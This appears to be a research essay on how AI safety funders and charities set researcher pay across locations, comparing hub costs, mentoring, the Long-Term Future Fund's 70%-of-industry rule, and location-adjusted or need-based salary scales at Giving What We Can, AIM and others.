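A mentor in a hub costs the same wherever the researcher lives. Add a fixed mentoring cost of $30,000 a year for each researcher to the earlier example. The hub post now costs $180,000 and the other $120,000. Dividing one by the other gives 0.67, so output can be only 33% lower before the saving vanishes. In general, with a mentoring cost of *m*, the break-even output is

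($90,000 + *m*) ÷ ($150,000 + *m*)

Hiring in a lower-cost country looks less favorable if the funder is choosing between an experienced researcher in a hub, who needs no mentor, and a beginner elsewhere, who does. Mentoring then adds only to the cost of the beginner.

| Mentoring cost per year | Output loss at break-even if both need a mentor | Output loss at break-even if only the distant researcher does |
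|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | 40% |
| $30,000 | 33% | 20% |
| $60,000 | 29% | 0% |
| $150,000 | 20% | No saving unless output is 60% higher |

These calculations assume that money can buy more mentoring. Suppose instead that a mentor has room for five people and no other mentor is available. Excluding the mentor's pay, five hub researchers would produce five units of research for $750,000. Five researchers elsewhere, each producing 80% as much, would produce four units for $450,000. Each unit would cost less, but the mentor's time would yield less research. Hiring elsewhere makes sense only if the $300,000 saved can buy at least one unit of research that doesn't need that mentor.

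The Bogotá organiser said the limit was time, including time for mentoring, outreach and follow-up. A salary would free more of that time, but the organiser is a political scientist, and technical judgement is harder to buy. Volunteers can provide some of that judgement. The Bogotá site had mentors throughout the weekend, some in the room and some online from Europe. The organiser believed that no other site had this support, which may help to explain Bogotá's results.

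### Moving researchers to Blackpool and Belgrade

The longest-running attempt to move people somewhere cheaper is in Blackpool, a town in the north of England about four hours from London. The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR) opened there in 2018 as the EA Hotel. It houses 15 to 20 people at a time, mostly early in their careers or changing careers. CEEALAR currently charges them between nothing and £900 a month for a room and vegan food, depending on their means. They can stay for six weeks at first and up to a year in total, and some also receive a stipend.

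The cost per resident at CEEALAR has roughly doubled. An early fundraising page put it at about £6,000 a year. A later appeal, *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (Blackpool, UK)*, gave a running cost of £12,500 a month for an average of 20 grantees, or £7,500 each per year. By late 2025, CEEALAR was asking for £270,000 to support about 20 people through 2026, or £13,500 each (CEEALAR, Ujvari and EP, 2025, *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*). That budget includes new programmes and an expansion. The £270,000 figure may also understate the budget, because the same appeal describes a funding gap of £330,000 as about 90% of the budget, which would imply a total of about £367,000, or £18,300 per resident.

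Empty rooms raise the cost per resident. CEEALAR spent £165,577 in the year to October 2024, according to its public financial record, *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*. Its *Annual Report 2023/24* (2024) gives an average occupancy of 56% for that year, against a target of 80%. If the building had 20 places, it held about 11 people at a cost of £14,800 each. With 30 places, the cost would be £9,900. Reaching the target on the same spending would have cut either figure by 30%. CEEALAR blamed the low occupancy partly on a shortage of funds, so unreliable funding had reduced the saving that donors were paying for.

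CEEALAR puts its costs at about half those of London or San Francisco. In *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof*, an earlier exchange with donors, the operations manager wrote on behalf of Colbourn that funding independent researchers cost about three times as much. But only part of the difference comes from Blackpool's prices. Residents share a kitchen and sometimes a bedroom, and most have no salary to save from. People can live frugally in hubs too. One visitor to San Francisco, who slept in a cheap shared flat and ate beans and office leftovers, put the extra cost over a non-hub city in Europe at about $1,100 a month, more than half of it for membership of a shared office.

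It is harder to tell whether residents produce as much as they would elsewhere. The 2025 appeal claims that residents were 106% more productive than they would otherwise have been, but does not explain how CEEALAR measured this, and CEEALAR was still planning a proper system for tracking results in 2026. The operations manager had earlier estimated that, of about 200 past guests whose later work was known, at least half still worked on causes important to effective altruists and roughly ten had high-impact jobs. One success is easier to trace: the organisers of a British AI safety training camp met at CEEALAR, and one of them later co-founded ML4Good, which had a grant to run 18 such camps.

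The house's finances remain fragile. In August 2025, the trustees reported that they could cover operating costs until mid-2026. By November, the appeal gave them about four months. The listing *Grantee Residency* still advertised places at the house in 2026.

Dušan Nešić, who became a CEEALAR trustee in 2023, opened a smaller office in Belgrade, Serbia, which cost about €550 a month. *AI Safety Hub Serbia Official Opening* presents CEEALAR as the model for it. Six people could work there comfortably, so a desk would have cost about €90 a month if the office were full. Nešić hoped to have around five people there at all times. Belgrade AI Safety's *AI Safety Serbia Hub Office Space for Frugal AI Safety Researchers* reports that ten months after the office opened, one researcher came in most days and a handful of others had visited.

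The main obstacle was paying for staff, not rent. Donors had covered the rent for a while, but there was no money to employ anyone to promote the office or organise events, and Nešić ran it as a volunteer alongside a full-time job. Austin Chen of Manifund, who gave money twice, worried that small grants could keep the office open without making it busy enough to be valuable. He was also unsure whether the field should start new hubs or concentrate on a few.

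Visa rules gave some visitors a better reason to come than low living costs. Russian and Chinese citizens can stay in Serbia much more easily than in Britain or the European Union, and two early guests needed somewhere to work while they waited out visa limits. For people like them, the alternative to Belgrade may be not working near colleagues at all, which would make a comparison with a London researcher's output irrelevant. The office's present status is unclear. Manifund's last recorded donation to it was $5,000 around the end of 2024, and Nešić has posted no later progress report there.

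The saving on people hired where they already live can shrink as they gain experience, because hub employers may start to compete for them. If the researcher in the break-even example needs a rise from $90,000 to $120,000 to stay, the funder breaks even at a 20% loss of output instead of 40%, before counting any mentoring costs.

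## Paying the local market rate

Paying the local market rate means finding out what people earn for similar work where the employee lives and offering about that much. The employer needs to know what its rivals would pay, but not what rent or childcare costs.

### The 70% rule

In AI safety, the clearest published version of this rule came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants between 2017 and 2026 for work on long-term risks to humanity, mostly from AI. In 2023, the fund explained how its managers commonly set stipends. A manager estimated what the grantee would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to work, and compared 70% of that salary with the amount requested. If the two were close, the grantee got the full request. If not, the manager considered changing the amount based on other factors, such as the grantee's track record.

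Suppose similar work pays $60,000 a year, and 70% of that is $42,000. A request for $40,000 is close enough to approve, and the manager would probably trim a request for $60,000. But a request for $20,000 might go through unchanged, because the fund said it was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one, so the rule did little for applicants who didn't know what others asked for.

The fund linked stipends to industry pay because many of its grantees could get well-paid jobs in technology or finance, and small grants would push some of them to do so. But Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, worried that matching industry salaries might attract people who hoped to get away with producing very little, since grantees have little supervision. His compromise was to take 30% off industry pay, which gave applicants a figure they could work out themselves.

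Habryka also thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Wise (2022) similarly warned in *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses* that grantees often pay both the employer's and the employee's share of taxes. Adding 20 to 40% to the industry salary and then taking off 30% leaves 84 to 98% of it, so the addition could almost cancel the discount. The fund's written procedure did not include this addition. Habryka cited both the discount and the addition when he explained a stipend of $220,000 for a year's work by an experienced alignment researcher. This implies an industry salary of about $314,000 if he applied only the discount, or $224,000 to $262,000 if he applied both.

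Managers could depart from the rule. One guest manager told potential applicants that the fund probably wouldn't pay 70% of an industry salary to someone who could earn $300,000, but might pay 100% or more to someone who could earn $50,000. These exceptions would narrow the gap between places. The higher industry salary is six times the lower one, but the higher stipend would be at most 4.2 times the lower one. Living costs and family circumstances could also affect the stipend.

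### What the funders do now

The fund closed in August 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers thought their other work was more valuable, and that unusual grants, including some to individuals, were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. The managers set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining money for existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

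EA Funds launched the successor without a published formula for stipends. It plans quarterly reports that describe sample grants, which may eventually show what it pays people in different places. Caleb Parikh, who wrote down the 70% procedure, advises the new fund, so it may keep using that figure informally.

Coefficient Giving has no published rate for career changers either. Applicants to its *Career development and transition funding* programme submit an approximate budget of up to half a page. Grantees must report any other income, and Coefficient may then change the grant. The programme is open to applicants in any country, so a researcher in Bangalore, whom BlueDot cannot pay, can apply.

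Without a published rate, applicants have to guess. Wise noted that some people ask for more than makes sense while others are too frugal. Someone in San Francisco can ask friends what they received, but the first applicant from a city may know nobody to ask.

### One job in three cities

A software developer in the Czech Republic might want to spend a year on safety research. The Czech Statistical Office's *ICT specialists and their wages* (2026) puts average pay for software developers at 117,800 koruna a month in 2025, or about $67,000 a year at 21 koruna to the dollar. This is a national average, and developers in Prague probably earn more.

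The table uses invented salaries of $200,000 for San Francisco and $50,000 for a multinational company's office in Bangalore. Its last row uses an estimate from Aakrit Vaish, an Indian investor in AI companies. He told Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the West, that early-stage AI companies in India pay 50 to 75% of what Microsoft, Google or Meta pays for an equivalent role. The final column shows what each stipend would buy at average American prices, using the 2026 price level ratios and assuming San Francisco is 20% more expensive than the American average.

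| Comparison job | Yearly salary | 70% of it | What that buys, at average US prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, technology company (invented) | $200,000 | $140,000 | $117,000 |
| Prague, average Czech developer | $67,000 | $47,000 | $76,000 |
| Bangalore, multinational company (invented) | $50,000 | $35,000 | $167,000 |
| Bangalore, early-stage AI company (50–75% of the row above) | $25,000–$37,500 | $17,500–$26,250 | $83,000–$125,000 |

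One San Francisco stipend would pay for three developers in Prague or four in Bangalore. Yet the Bangalore developer could live better than the one in San Francisco if the stipend were based on the multinational's salary. The estimate that this stipend would buy what $167,000 buys in America is too high, because Bangalore is more expensive than India as a whole. But even at the higher estimate of India's price level, 0.29, the Bangalore stipend would buy what $121,000 buys in America.

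Vaish didn't specify whether he meant the American companies' pay in India or in California. The table is based on pay in India. If he meant California, the start-ups would be paying $100,000 to $150,000, and hiring in Bangalore would be more expensive than in Prague.

The 30% discount does more harm in low-paid jobs. In the imaginary city described earlier, an office manager earned $1,200 a month, exactly the cost of modest living. Under the 70% rule, the same person would get $840 and could not live on it.

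### Reading the fund's grant list

The fund published its grants from January 2022 to April 2023. One of the last was $6,000 to someone in Buenos Aires for six months of full-time study and research. The recipient also planned to start a local research group. The table compares this grant with other stipends from the fund. The final column gives the industry salary of which each stipend would be exactly 70%.

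| Grant | Total | Per month | Implied industry pay per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months in Buenos Aires, April 2023 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $1,430 |
| Six months of study and research projects, March 2023 | $26,150 | $4,360 | $6,230 |
| Six months of study and collaboration with researchers, March 2023 | $50,000 | $8,330 | $11,900 |
| Six months of self-study, July 2022 | $4,524 | $750 | $1,080 |
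| Four months of research and community building in South Africa, January 2023 | $12,000 | $3,000 | $4,290 |

The South African grant comes from Longterm Wiki, which copies entries from the fund's database.

The list doesn't show whether the fund paid an eighth as much for a month of work in Buenos Aires as for a month elsewhere, because it doesn't include the location of the $26,150 and $50,000 grants or the recipients' experience. It also leaves out the amounts they requested. Managers started from those amounts and were less inclined to raise low ones, so $6,000 may simply be what the applicant asked for.

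As far as the list shows, small stipends were not confined to lower-cost countries. One person, whose July 2022 entry names no country, got $1,000 for three months of self-study, less than the grant in Buenos Aires. The same person got $5,000 for another three months the following February. A change in local wages is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase in seven months. The second grant was for a specific experiment, and the applicant had probably learned more by then, including how much to request.

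Even so, the Buenos Aires grant was low by the fund's standards. In late 2024, one of its managers said a typical stipend was about $100,000 a year, the same monthly rate as the $50,000 grant. Luca De Leo, now a director of BAISH, received $14,000 for twelve months in 2022, or about $1,170 a month. Two low grants are weak evidence of a pattern, especially since a third, in South Africa, paid around three times as much per month. A fund manager who was asked about such differences cited part-time work, experience and living costs, but also called inconsistent grant sizes a known weakness.

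### University or technology company?

The 70% rule requires a manager to decide what counts as similar work. One reader of the fund's explanation noticed that most individual grantees were doing academic research and asked why the fund didn't use academic pay. One answer was that universities attract professors partly with prestige and job security. A grant offers neither, so a funder has to compete on pay, as companies do. Another participant added that most grantees were at the level of graduate students, postdocs or new professors, so the salaries of famous professors would be a poor guide.

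In Prague the choice can more than double a stipend. The Institute of Computer Science of the Czech Academy of Sciences offers postdocs 54,000 to 72,000 koruna a month, plus possible bonuses, for work that can include machine learning and involves no teaching (*Research Fellow / Postdoc positions*). Charles University offers about €2,900, or roughly 70,000 koruna, for research on trustworthy AI-based systems, and mentions Prague's lower living costs as an attraction (*Postdoctoral Research Positions*). The average wage for all jobs in the city was 62,307 koruna in mid-2025 (Pirodsky, 2025, *Average wages in Prague soar past CZK 62,000 monthly, highest in Czechia*). Someone with a doctorate in computer science may therefore earn no more than the average worker in Prague.

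| Comparison job | Koruna a month | 70% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Academy of Sciences postdoc, 2026 | 54,000–72,000 | 37,800–50,400 |
| Czech IT professional in education, 2025 | 63,461 | 44,400 |
| Czech IT professional in business, 2025 | 101,729 | 71,200 |
| Czech software developer, 2025 | 117,800 | 82,500 |

Applying the 30% discount only to industry pay brings the two benchmarks closer together. After the discount, the business salary almost equals the top of the postdoc range, and the developer's salary is about 15% above it. Discounting a postdoc's salary as well makes little sense, because someone who accepts academic pay has usually already given up money to do the kind of work they want.

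The choice also matters more than it used to. Czech IT professionals in business earned 48% more than those in government in 2018 and 76% more in 2025.

An employer's description of its pay may not show whether it pays the local market rate. The Complex Networks and Brain Dynamics group, which advertised the Academy's postdoc, also offered a tenure-track post at 55,000 to 80,000 koruna and described the salary as "matching the local price level". But the salary matches what Czech research institutes can afford, and software developers in Prague, who pay the same prices, earn much more.

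To find the local market rate, a funder could ask where the applicant would otherwise work, which would usually be a university for a philosopher and a company for a software developer. However, the two often work on the same safety research team. The Alignment of Complex Systems group, a safety lab hosted by Charles University, has advertised for both postdocs and research engineers. If each were paid their own market rate, the engineer would earn much more than the postdoc, even if they contributed equally to a project.

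### Indian firm or foreign employer?

Indian and foreign employers seem to compete for the same experienced engineers in Bangalore. A recruiter told Rest of World that he routinely sees the same shortlists at Indian AI start-ups and at the Indian offices of global technology firms. The head of a staffing company estimated that there is one qualified engineer for every ten generative AI vacancies. Recruiters have an interest in exaggerating shortages, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also been expanding their engineering work in India, so some engineers can earn a foreign employer's salary without leaving the country.

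Another recruiter said competition was strongest for people with five to 15 years' experience. A recent graduate might reasonably compare a stipend with an entry-level salary at an Indian firm, but someone with ten years' experience would probably turn down an offer based on the same comparison.

Start-ups offer more than their salaries suggest, because they add stock options and performance bonuses that a charity can't match. Vaish said many people would accept "that sort of 50% sacrifice" for the chance of a large payout later. A safety organisation has to attract people in other ways. Job security could be one, since layoffs and unpredictable American visas have made some Indian engineers warier of large American firms. But the organisation would need to offer contracts of several years, because a six-month stipend is less secure than the jobs those engineers worry about.

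The fund's wording left open whether a remote job for a Californian company counted as industry work in Bangalore. If it did, the local rate would be close to the foreign rate for the few people with such job offers, and much lower for colleagues who did similar work in the same city without them.

### When nobody nearby does the work

Some jobs have no local market rate. BAISH wants to pay someone to lead an AI safety community in Buenos Aires, and there may be no other such post in the city. A funder could base the salary on the closest ordinary occupation, such as teacher, events manager or charity administrator, but these may pay very different salaries. Even within Czech IT, software developers earn 43% more than network and system administrators.

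The applicant's previous salary is easier to find out, but it may come from an unrelated market. Coefficient gave Cecil Abungu a grant in 2020 to move from constitutional law into AI governance research, and he has since worked with ILINA, a programme that builds capacity for such research in Africa. A lawyer's salary would be a reasonable guide to what such a person gives up, but it wouldn't help much in valuing the new work. If pay were based on previous salary, a colleague who had come from teaching would also get a different amount for the same work.

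The first AI safety employer in a place and its donors partly set the local market rate. If BAISH hired a community lead at its proposed $3,000 a month, the next group in Argentina would probably use that figure as its benchmark.

### Arguments about the rule

The rule appeals to donors mainly because it leaves money for other work. At $100,000 a year, $1 million pays for ten years of one person's time, and at the Buenos Aires rate it would pay for 83. A commenter whose organisation treats patients in rural Uganda found it hard to accept spending $100,000 on six months of one person's safety research when the same sum could treat more than 50,000 people. Funders' budgets also shrink. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been large donors to the field, collapsed in late 2022, and afterwards Habryka was unsure whether the fund should cut stipends substantially and accept losing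 some talented people.

The rule also keeps grantees' pay roughly level with pay at local institutions, so a safety group is less likely to hire away much of the nearest computer science department. In Prague, this favours using university pay as the benchmark. The worry that people will apply for the money is also stronger where wages are low. A six-month stipend of $50,000 is about three times Argentina's yearly output per person, so it could attract applicants with no interest in AI safety.

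Critics object that a funder who copies local wages also copies the inequalities in them. Among Czech IT professionals in 2025, women earned 83,028 koruna a month on average and men 103,282. A manager who accurately predicted each grantee's industry salary and offered 70% of it would, on average, pay women about 20% less than men. Part of that gap may come from men and women doing different IT jobs, but that matters little to a woman who would be paid less than a man for the same research.

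A funder can avoid this by estimating pay for the role instead of predicting what a particular person would earn. The fund's explanation mixed the two by referring both to similar work and to what the grantee would earn. Setting pay by role removes differences in pay between people in one city, but not the difference between Bangalore and San Francisco, which exists partly because immigration rules stop Indian engineers from taking jobs in California. Defenders of the rule can rightly reply that a small fund cannot correct the world's labour markets and that every extra dollar for one grantee comes out of another's grant, but neither point settles whether the pay is fair.

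The practical objection is that the rule fails when staff have offers from abroad. Suppose a Bangalore engineer earns $26,000 under the start-up benchmark, and a multinational offers $50,000. If others can do the job, the funder can let the engineer leave and hire a replacement at the same rate. If only a handful of people in the country can do it, the funder has to treat the foreign offer as the market rate and pay more. It will often learn about the offer only when the engineer is about to resign, and a colleague with the same skills may not have looked for another job. Raising only the first engineer's salary would reward people for threatening to leave, while raising both salaries would pay a foreign employer's rate to someone without a foreign offer.

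## Adjusting a common pay scale for living costs or personal need

An employer that wants to pay equally skilled colleagues by the same rule can set one salary for each role and adjust it only for location. It then doesn't need to know what rival firms in Bangalore offer, but it has to choose a base location, a price index and how much of the difference in prices to reflect in salaries.

### The formula

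Call the salary at the base location *B*, and the cost of living in the employee's city relative to the base location *c*. If the employer adjusts a fraction *a* of the salary and leaves the remainder alone, then

pay = *B* × [(1 − *a*) + *a* × *c*]

Suppose *B* is $100,000, *c* is 0.4 and the employer adjusts half of *B*. The employer leaves $50,000 unchanged and multiplies the other $50,000 by 0.4 to get $20,000, so the salary is $70,000. The table also shows a city 25% more expensive than the base.

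| Adjustment | Pay where *c* = 0.4 | What that buys, at base prices | Pay where *c* = 1.25 | What that buys, at base prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (*a* = 1) | $40,000 | $100,000 | $125,000 | $100,000 |
| Half (*a* = 0.5) | $70,000 | $175,000 | $112,500 | $90,000 |
| None (*a* = 0) | $100,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |

Only full adjustment gives everyone the same standard of living. Under half adjustment, the employer and employee split the difference in living costs. In the cheaper city, the employer saves $30,000 and the employee gets $30,000 more than they need to live as well as a colleague in the base city. In the expensive city, the employer covers only half the extra cost, so the employee lives less well than that colleague.

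One reason to adjust only part of a salary is that people don't spend all of it locally. The formula has the same form as the one for project budgets, with *a* in place of the local share of spending. Someone who spends half their pay on rent and food, and the other half on flights, savings in dollars and a student loan from abroad, needs *a* to be 0.5 to maintain the same standard of living. Someone who grew up in the cheaper city and plans to retire there spends nearly everything locally, so setting *a* to 0.5 makes them much better off.

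Even after adjustment, a common scale can set salaries far from local market rates. In the imaginary city described earlier, half adjustment would give the office manager $4,200 a month and the engineer $10,500. The engineer would earn more than the $9,000 foreign firms pay, but the office manager would earn three and a half times the local rate. One donor has argued that a charity should never pay more than the private sector would for comparable work, because the excess turns the employee into a beneficiary. An employer could cap salaries to prevent this, but it would then need the local pay data that the common scale was meant to make unnecessary.

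### Half of base pay at Giving What We Can

The most detailed public example of such a pay scale comes from outside AI safety. Giving What We Can (2023), a charity that asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, has staff in several countries and sets their pay with one calculator. It ties the start of its second salary band to the average income in Oxford and adds 10% for each promotion. It then adjusts half of base pay for the cost of living. For experience, it adds £500 for each relevant year elsewhere and £1,000 for each year at the charity, up to £10,000. It also pays a bonus for a few roles that need scarce skills, such as software engineering.

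Suppose base pay is £36,000 and an employee is two levels above it, at £43,560. In a city where living costs are 40% of Oxford's, adjusting for half the difference reduces this to about £30,500. Six years of relevant experience elsewhere and two years at the charity add £5,000, for a total of about £35,500. The policy applies the location adjustment to base pay, so the £5,000 is presumably the same everywhere and buys more in the cheaper city.

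The table shows what the calculator produces, using Giving What We Can's 2026 job advertisements for *Partnerships Associate*, *Grants & Operations Associate* and *Research Director*.

| Post | New York | London | Barcelona | Lower-cost city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships associate | $65,000–75,000 | £43,000–53,000 | €35,000–45,000 | Nairobi: $34,000–44,000 |
| Grants and operations associate | $65,000–76,000 | £46,000–53,000 | €39,000–45,000 | Warsaw: 169,000–194,000 złoty |
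| Research director | $120,000–145,000 | £85,000–105,000 | €75,000–90,000 | – |

At $1.35 to the pound, the middle of the Nairobi range is about 60% of the middle of the London range. Living costs differ by more. The crowd-sourced scores in Salary Converter's *London VS Nairobi* are 87.5 for London and 24.7 for Nairobi, which gives a rough, mainly illustrative *c* of about 0.28. The IMF's national price levels for Kenya and Britain give 0.39. The partnerships associate in Nairobi can therefore buy between one and a half times and twice as much as the one in London.

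With London as the base and *c* at 0.28, half adjustment would give Nairobi staff 64% of London pay rather than 60%. The difference is probably due to using Oxford as the base. If Oxford is 20% cheaper than London, the formula raises London salaries above the base and lowers Nairobi salaries below it, so Nairobi pay is 60% of London pay.

At €1.15 to the pound, the partnerships associate and the research director both earn roughly a quarter less in Barcelona than in London, a difference of about £13,000 for the associate and £23,000 for the director. In Nairobi, this charity offers an associate about as much as the $36,000 a year BAISH requested for a senior post in Buenos Aires, where prices are higher.

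### Letting staff name what they need

AIM, which starts new charities to tackle problems such as poverty and factory farming, also adjusts pay for half of the difference in living costs, but it bases pay on personal need. Since 2026 its full-time range in London has been £40,000 to £90,000 before tax. An employee's place in the range depends on what they need for a modest, sustainable life, given their dependants, health and debts, and not on seniority, experience, performance or market rates.

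Each employee works out a private budget that AIM never sees, then proposes one salary and gives the main circumstances behind it. AIM doesn't negotiate or question how people live, and it accepts requests that fit the policy and that it can responsibly afford. To help people judge what is reasonable, it provides worked examples, and its executives have shared their own requests. AIM reviews salaries every April and whenever someone's circumstances change.

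Before the change, all staff earned between roughly £42,000 and £55,000, and in 18 months AIM lost its preferred candidate at least three times over a gap of around £5,000 a year. A staff survey in April 2026 added to its doubts about such low pay. Under the new policy, staff requested salaries well below the ceiling, although nearly everyone AIM consulted outside the organisation had thought the policy was mad because staff would all ask for the maximum. The average salary rose by about £10,000; the median had previously been about £49,000. For a staff of just over 20, the increase adds about £200,000 a year before employer taxes.

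This is encouraging evidence about trust, but it comes from people who had already accepted low pay. AIM expects future hires to use more of the range. The executives' examples may also have kept requests down, and a new employee in Nairobi who has never met the executives might interpret those examples differently. The Long-Term Future Fund's practice of approving low requests unchanged had a similar weakness.

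The location adjustment doesn't fit well with the idea of paying by need. With *c* at 0.28, the range in Nairobi would be £25,600 to £57,600. The minimum would buy as much there as £91,000 does in London, slightly more than the London maximum. AIM would have to adjust the whole salary if need depended only on local prices, but it also counts existing debt as a need, and living in Kenya doesn't reduce a loan taken out in Britain. In a city 25% more expensive than London, the minimum would be £45,000, but it would take £50,000 to buy what £40,000 buys in London. An employee there would have to ask for more than the minimum, which the range easily allows.

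An employer can also calculate need instead of asking employees what they need. SELC, an American nonprofit outside AI safety, uses a form that covers family size, dependants and local living costs. Its base salaries assume that basic living costs are 70% of pay, so a person whose basic costs are $42,000 would start from $60,000. Under this rule, pay doesn't depend on how willing someone is to ask for more. However, the employer has to know about people's families, and a formula can't account for every expensive illness or ageing parent.

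Neither version rewards good work with a pay rise. One reader of an earlier account of AIM's approach predicted that ambitious employees would leave after a few years, particularly those whose work has no visible measure of success. The reader suggested performance-related rises that staff could decline if they didn't need the money. That would keep the recognition, but someone with three children could rarely afford to decline, so the people known for declining rises would mostly be those with few expenses.

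AIM now also lets participants in its programme for new founders choose their own pay, which used to be £1,900 a month by default. The amount is normally $2,000 to $5,000 a month, and AIM encourages people in cheaper places to ask for less. An AI safety fellowship could copy this more easily than AIM's policy of letting staff choose their salaries, because a mistake costs a few months' stipend rather than a permanent salary.

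### What AI safety employers publish

Several organisations that work on AI risk vary pay by location, but their job advertisements give no formula.

80,000 Hours' *Recruiting Associate / Specialist* comes closest. The organisation helps people find careers that address pressing problems, now mainly risks from AI, and in mid-2026 it offered £78,091 to £100,831 in London and £67,553 to £87,224 for remote staff outside the United States. Both ends of the remote range are 13.5% below London. For someone in Nairobi, with *c* at 0.28, this is equivalent to adjusting about a fifth of the salary:

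(1 − 0.865) ÷ (1 − 0.28) = 0.19

A single remote band is easy to run and needs no city index, but it seems to pay the same in Nairobi as in Zurich. (Elsewhere in the same advertisement, the figure for remote staff is £80,000 to £90,000, perhaps left over from an earlier version.)

GovAI, which researches how to govern AI, has published salary ranges only for expensive cities. Its 2025 job listing *Research Fellow* offered £80,000 to £100,000 in London and more in places such as the San Francisco Bay Area, but did not mention lower pay in cheaper places. Its listing *Hiring Specialist* refers to a set of salary principles and offers £74,000 to £91,000 in London or $120,000 to $145,000 in Washington. At $1.35 to the pound, the Washington range is nearly 20% higher.

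The Cooperative AI Foundation, which backed the Cape Town fellowship, considers both competence and local living costs when setting pay, according to its listings *Administration Associate* and *Chief Executive Officer*. But it expected to fill both posts in Britain, and its team was spread over Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and France, so the rule has had little chance to produce large differences in pay. LawAI, which works on law and AI, advertises $90,000 to $120,000 for a recruitment manager "depending on experience and location", so an applicant can't tell how much of the $30,000 range is for location.

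Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, seems to have started adjusting pay for location. Its advertisement for an economics researcher offered $110,000 to $150,000, depending on experience. In 2026, its advertisement for *Researcher, Evaluations* offered $115,000 to $200,000, depending on experience and location, and another promised more than the usual range for exceptional candidates "in key locations". The $115,000 minimum is high by the standards of lower-cost countries. A researcher hired at that salary in Buenos Aires would earn more than three times what BAISH proposed for its senior staff.

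ADD, a development charity, has gone further than any of these towards a published common scale, though it still plans two scales, one for Africa and Asia and one for Europe and the United States. It bases pay on purchasing power parity rather than local labour markets, and is moving staff to the new system over three years. Staff in two grades get a flat global rate instead.

### When living costs change after the offer

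The value of *c* changes with inflation and exchange rates, but a partially adjusted salary reflects only part of the change. If *c* for Buenos Aires had been 0.30 at the start of 2024, that year's 70% rise in Argentine prices, measured in dollars, would have raised it to 0.51. A half-adjusted salary of $65,000 would have risen by only 16%, to $75,500, at the next review. The employee could still have bought more than a colleague at the base, but about a third less than a year earlier.

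The conversion method also affects pay. Epoch AI usually pays in local currency, at the average exchange rate over one year. If the price of a dollar climbs steadily from 1,000 to 1,400 pesos during that year, the average is 1,200. A salary of $5,000 a month then becomes 6 million pesos, although it would be 7 million at the current rate. The employee gains from this method when the peso strengthens.

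Project Fair's *Position statements*, from a university project on pay in the aid sector, recommends setting and paying salaries in local currency except in very unusual circumstances. When inflation is high, it favours a temporary cost-of-living allowance, which the employer can later fold into base pay if prices stay high. An employer can introduce an allowance within weeks instead of waiting for the yearly update of a salary calculator.

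### Does adjustment subsidise expensive cities?

When Giving What We Can published its calculator, one reader objected that it paid people to live in expensive places. The reader argued that a flat salary would be simpler, and people could choose whether to spend it on rent in San Francisco or on something else. The objection is partly right, because under half adjustment the donor in the earlier example pays an extra $12,500 a year for someone who lives in a city 25% more expensive than the base. But the employee has to cover the other $12,500 of the added living costs, so they would have no financial reason to move there.

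A defender of adjustment replied that many mid-career people settled where the jobs in their field were, at a time when remote work was rare, and never really chose an expensive city over a cheap one. Since then they have bought flats that might cost 10% of the price to sell, married people whose careers depend on the city, and had children who now have friends at school. The defender was more open to flat pay for new graduates, who have fewer such ties.

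The critic answered that paying people more for having ties to a place encourages them to form such ties. That effect seems weak for a charity with 20 staff. People want to live near their children's grandparents however a small employer sets pay, and the wider job market has far more influence on where they settle. The worry would be more serious if most funders in a field adopted the same rule.

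The critic's point about mobile staff is stronger. Someone willing to live anywhere gains most from flat pay, because they can take a London salary to a cheaper city and keep everything they save on living costs. Full adjustment removes that gain and half adjustment halves it. An employer that wanted its staff to move gradually from London to somewhere like Blackpool would discourage them by cutting their pay in proportion to the rent.

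Under flat pay, people with ties to expensive cities would have to accept a much lower standard of living than their colleagues, and many would turn the job down. The remaining applicants in those cities would be more likely to have a wealthy partner or savings. Paying a San Francisco salary in every city would keep these applicants, but the same budget would buy much less work. How much this matters depends on where the good candidates are. Losing applicants from San Francisco matters much more to a team that needs experienced alignment researchers than to one that needs an events organiser in Nairobi.

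The critic also objected to choosing the best candidate first and calculating the salary afterwards, because the employer may overlook someone almost as good who would cost much less. The charity replied that its hiring managers do weigh cost and location when they decide whom to hire. The charity's defender supported this in principle but expected it to lead to an unpleasant auction. For example, the calculator might give $130,000 for the favourite and $100,000 for the runner-up, who lives somewhere cheaper. A manager who thinks the favourite is only 10% better might ask them to accept $109,000, then invite the runner-up to undercut that. An employer can avoid the auction by comparing the two calculated salaries and refusing to bargain over either.

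Another defence is that living costs roughly indicate what people could earn elsewhere and how productive they are. Moretti's finding that inventors produce more in large clusters gives this some support. But a price index would make the same adjustment for two engineers in Bangalore even if only one had an offer from a multinational, so it is a poor substitute for asking about other offers.

The defender chose half adjustment as the least bad compromise, since it can never be more than 50 percentage points from the right fraction. The error could still be large, up to $30,000 a year in either direction in the example with *c* at 0.4. In the charity's pay survey, staff disagreed more about the location adjustment than about anything else.

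### From London to Nairobi

Suppose the partnerships associate earns £48,000 in London, the middle of the range, and decides to move to Nairobi while keeping the same job. Giving What We Can recalculates pay after any significant change of location, so the salary would fall to about $39,000, or £28,900. The table compares this with other rules, taking *c* as 0.28.

| Rule | Pay in Nairobi | What it buys, at London prices |
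|---|---|---|
| Full adjustment | £13,400 | £48,000 |
| Giving What We Can's advertised range | £28,900 | £103,000 |
| Cut of 13.5%, as at 80,000 Hours | £41,500 | £148,000 |
| No adjustment | £48,000 | £171,000 |

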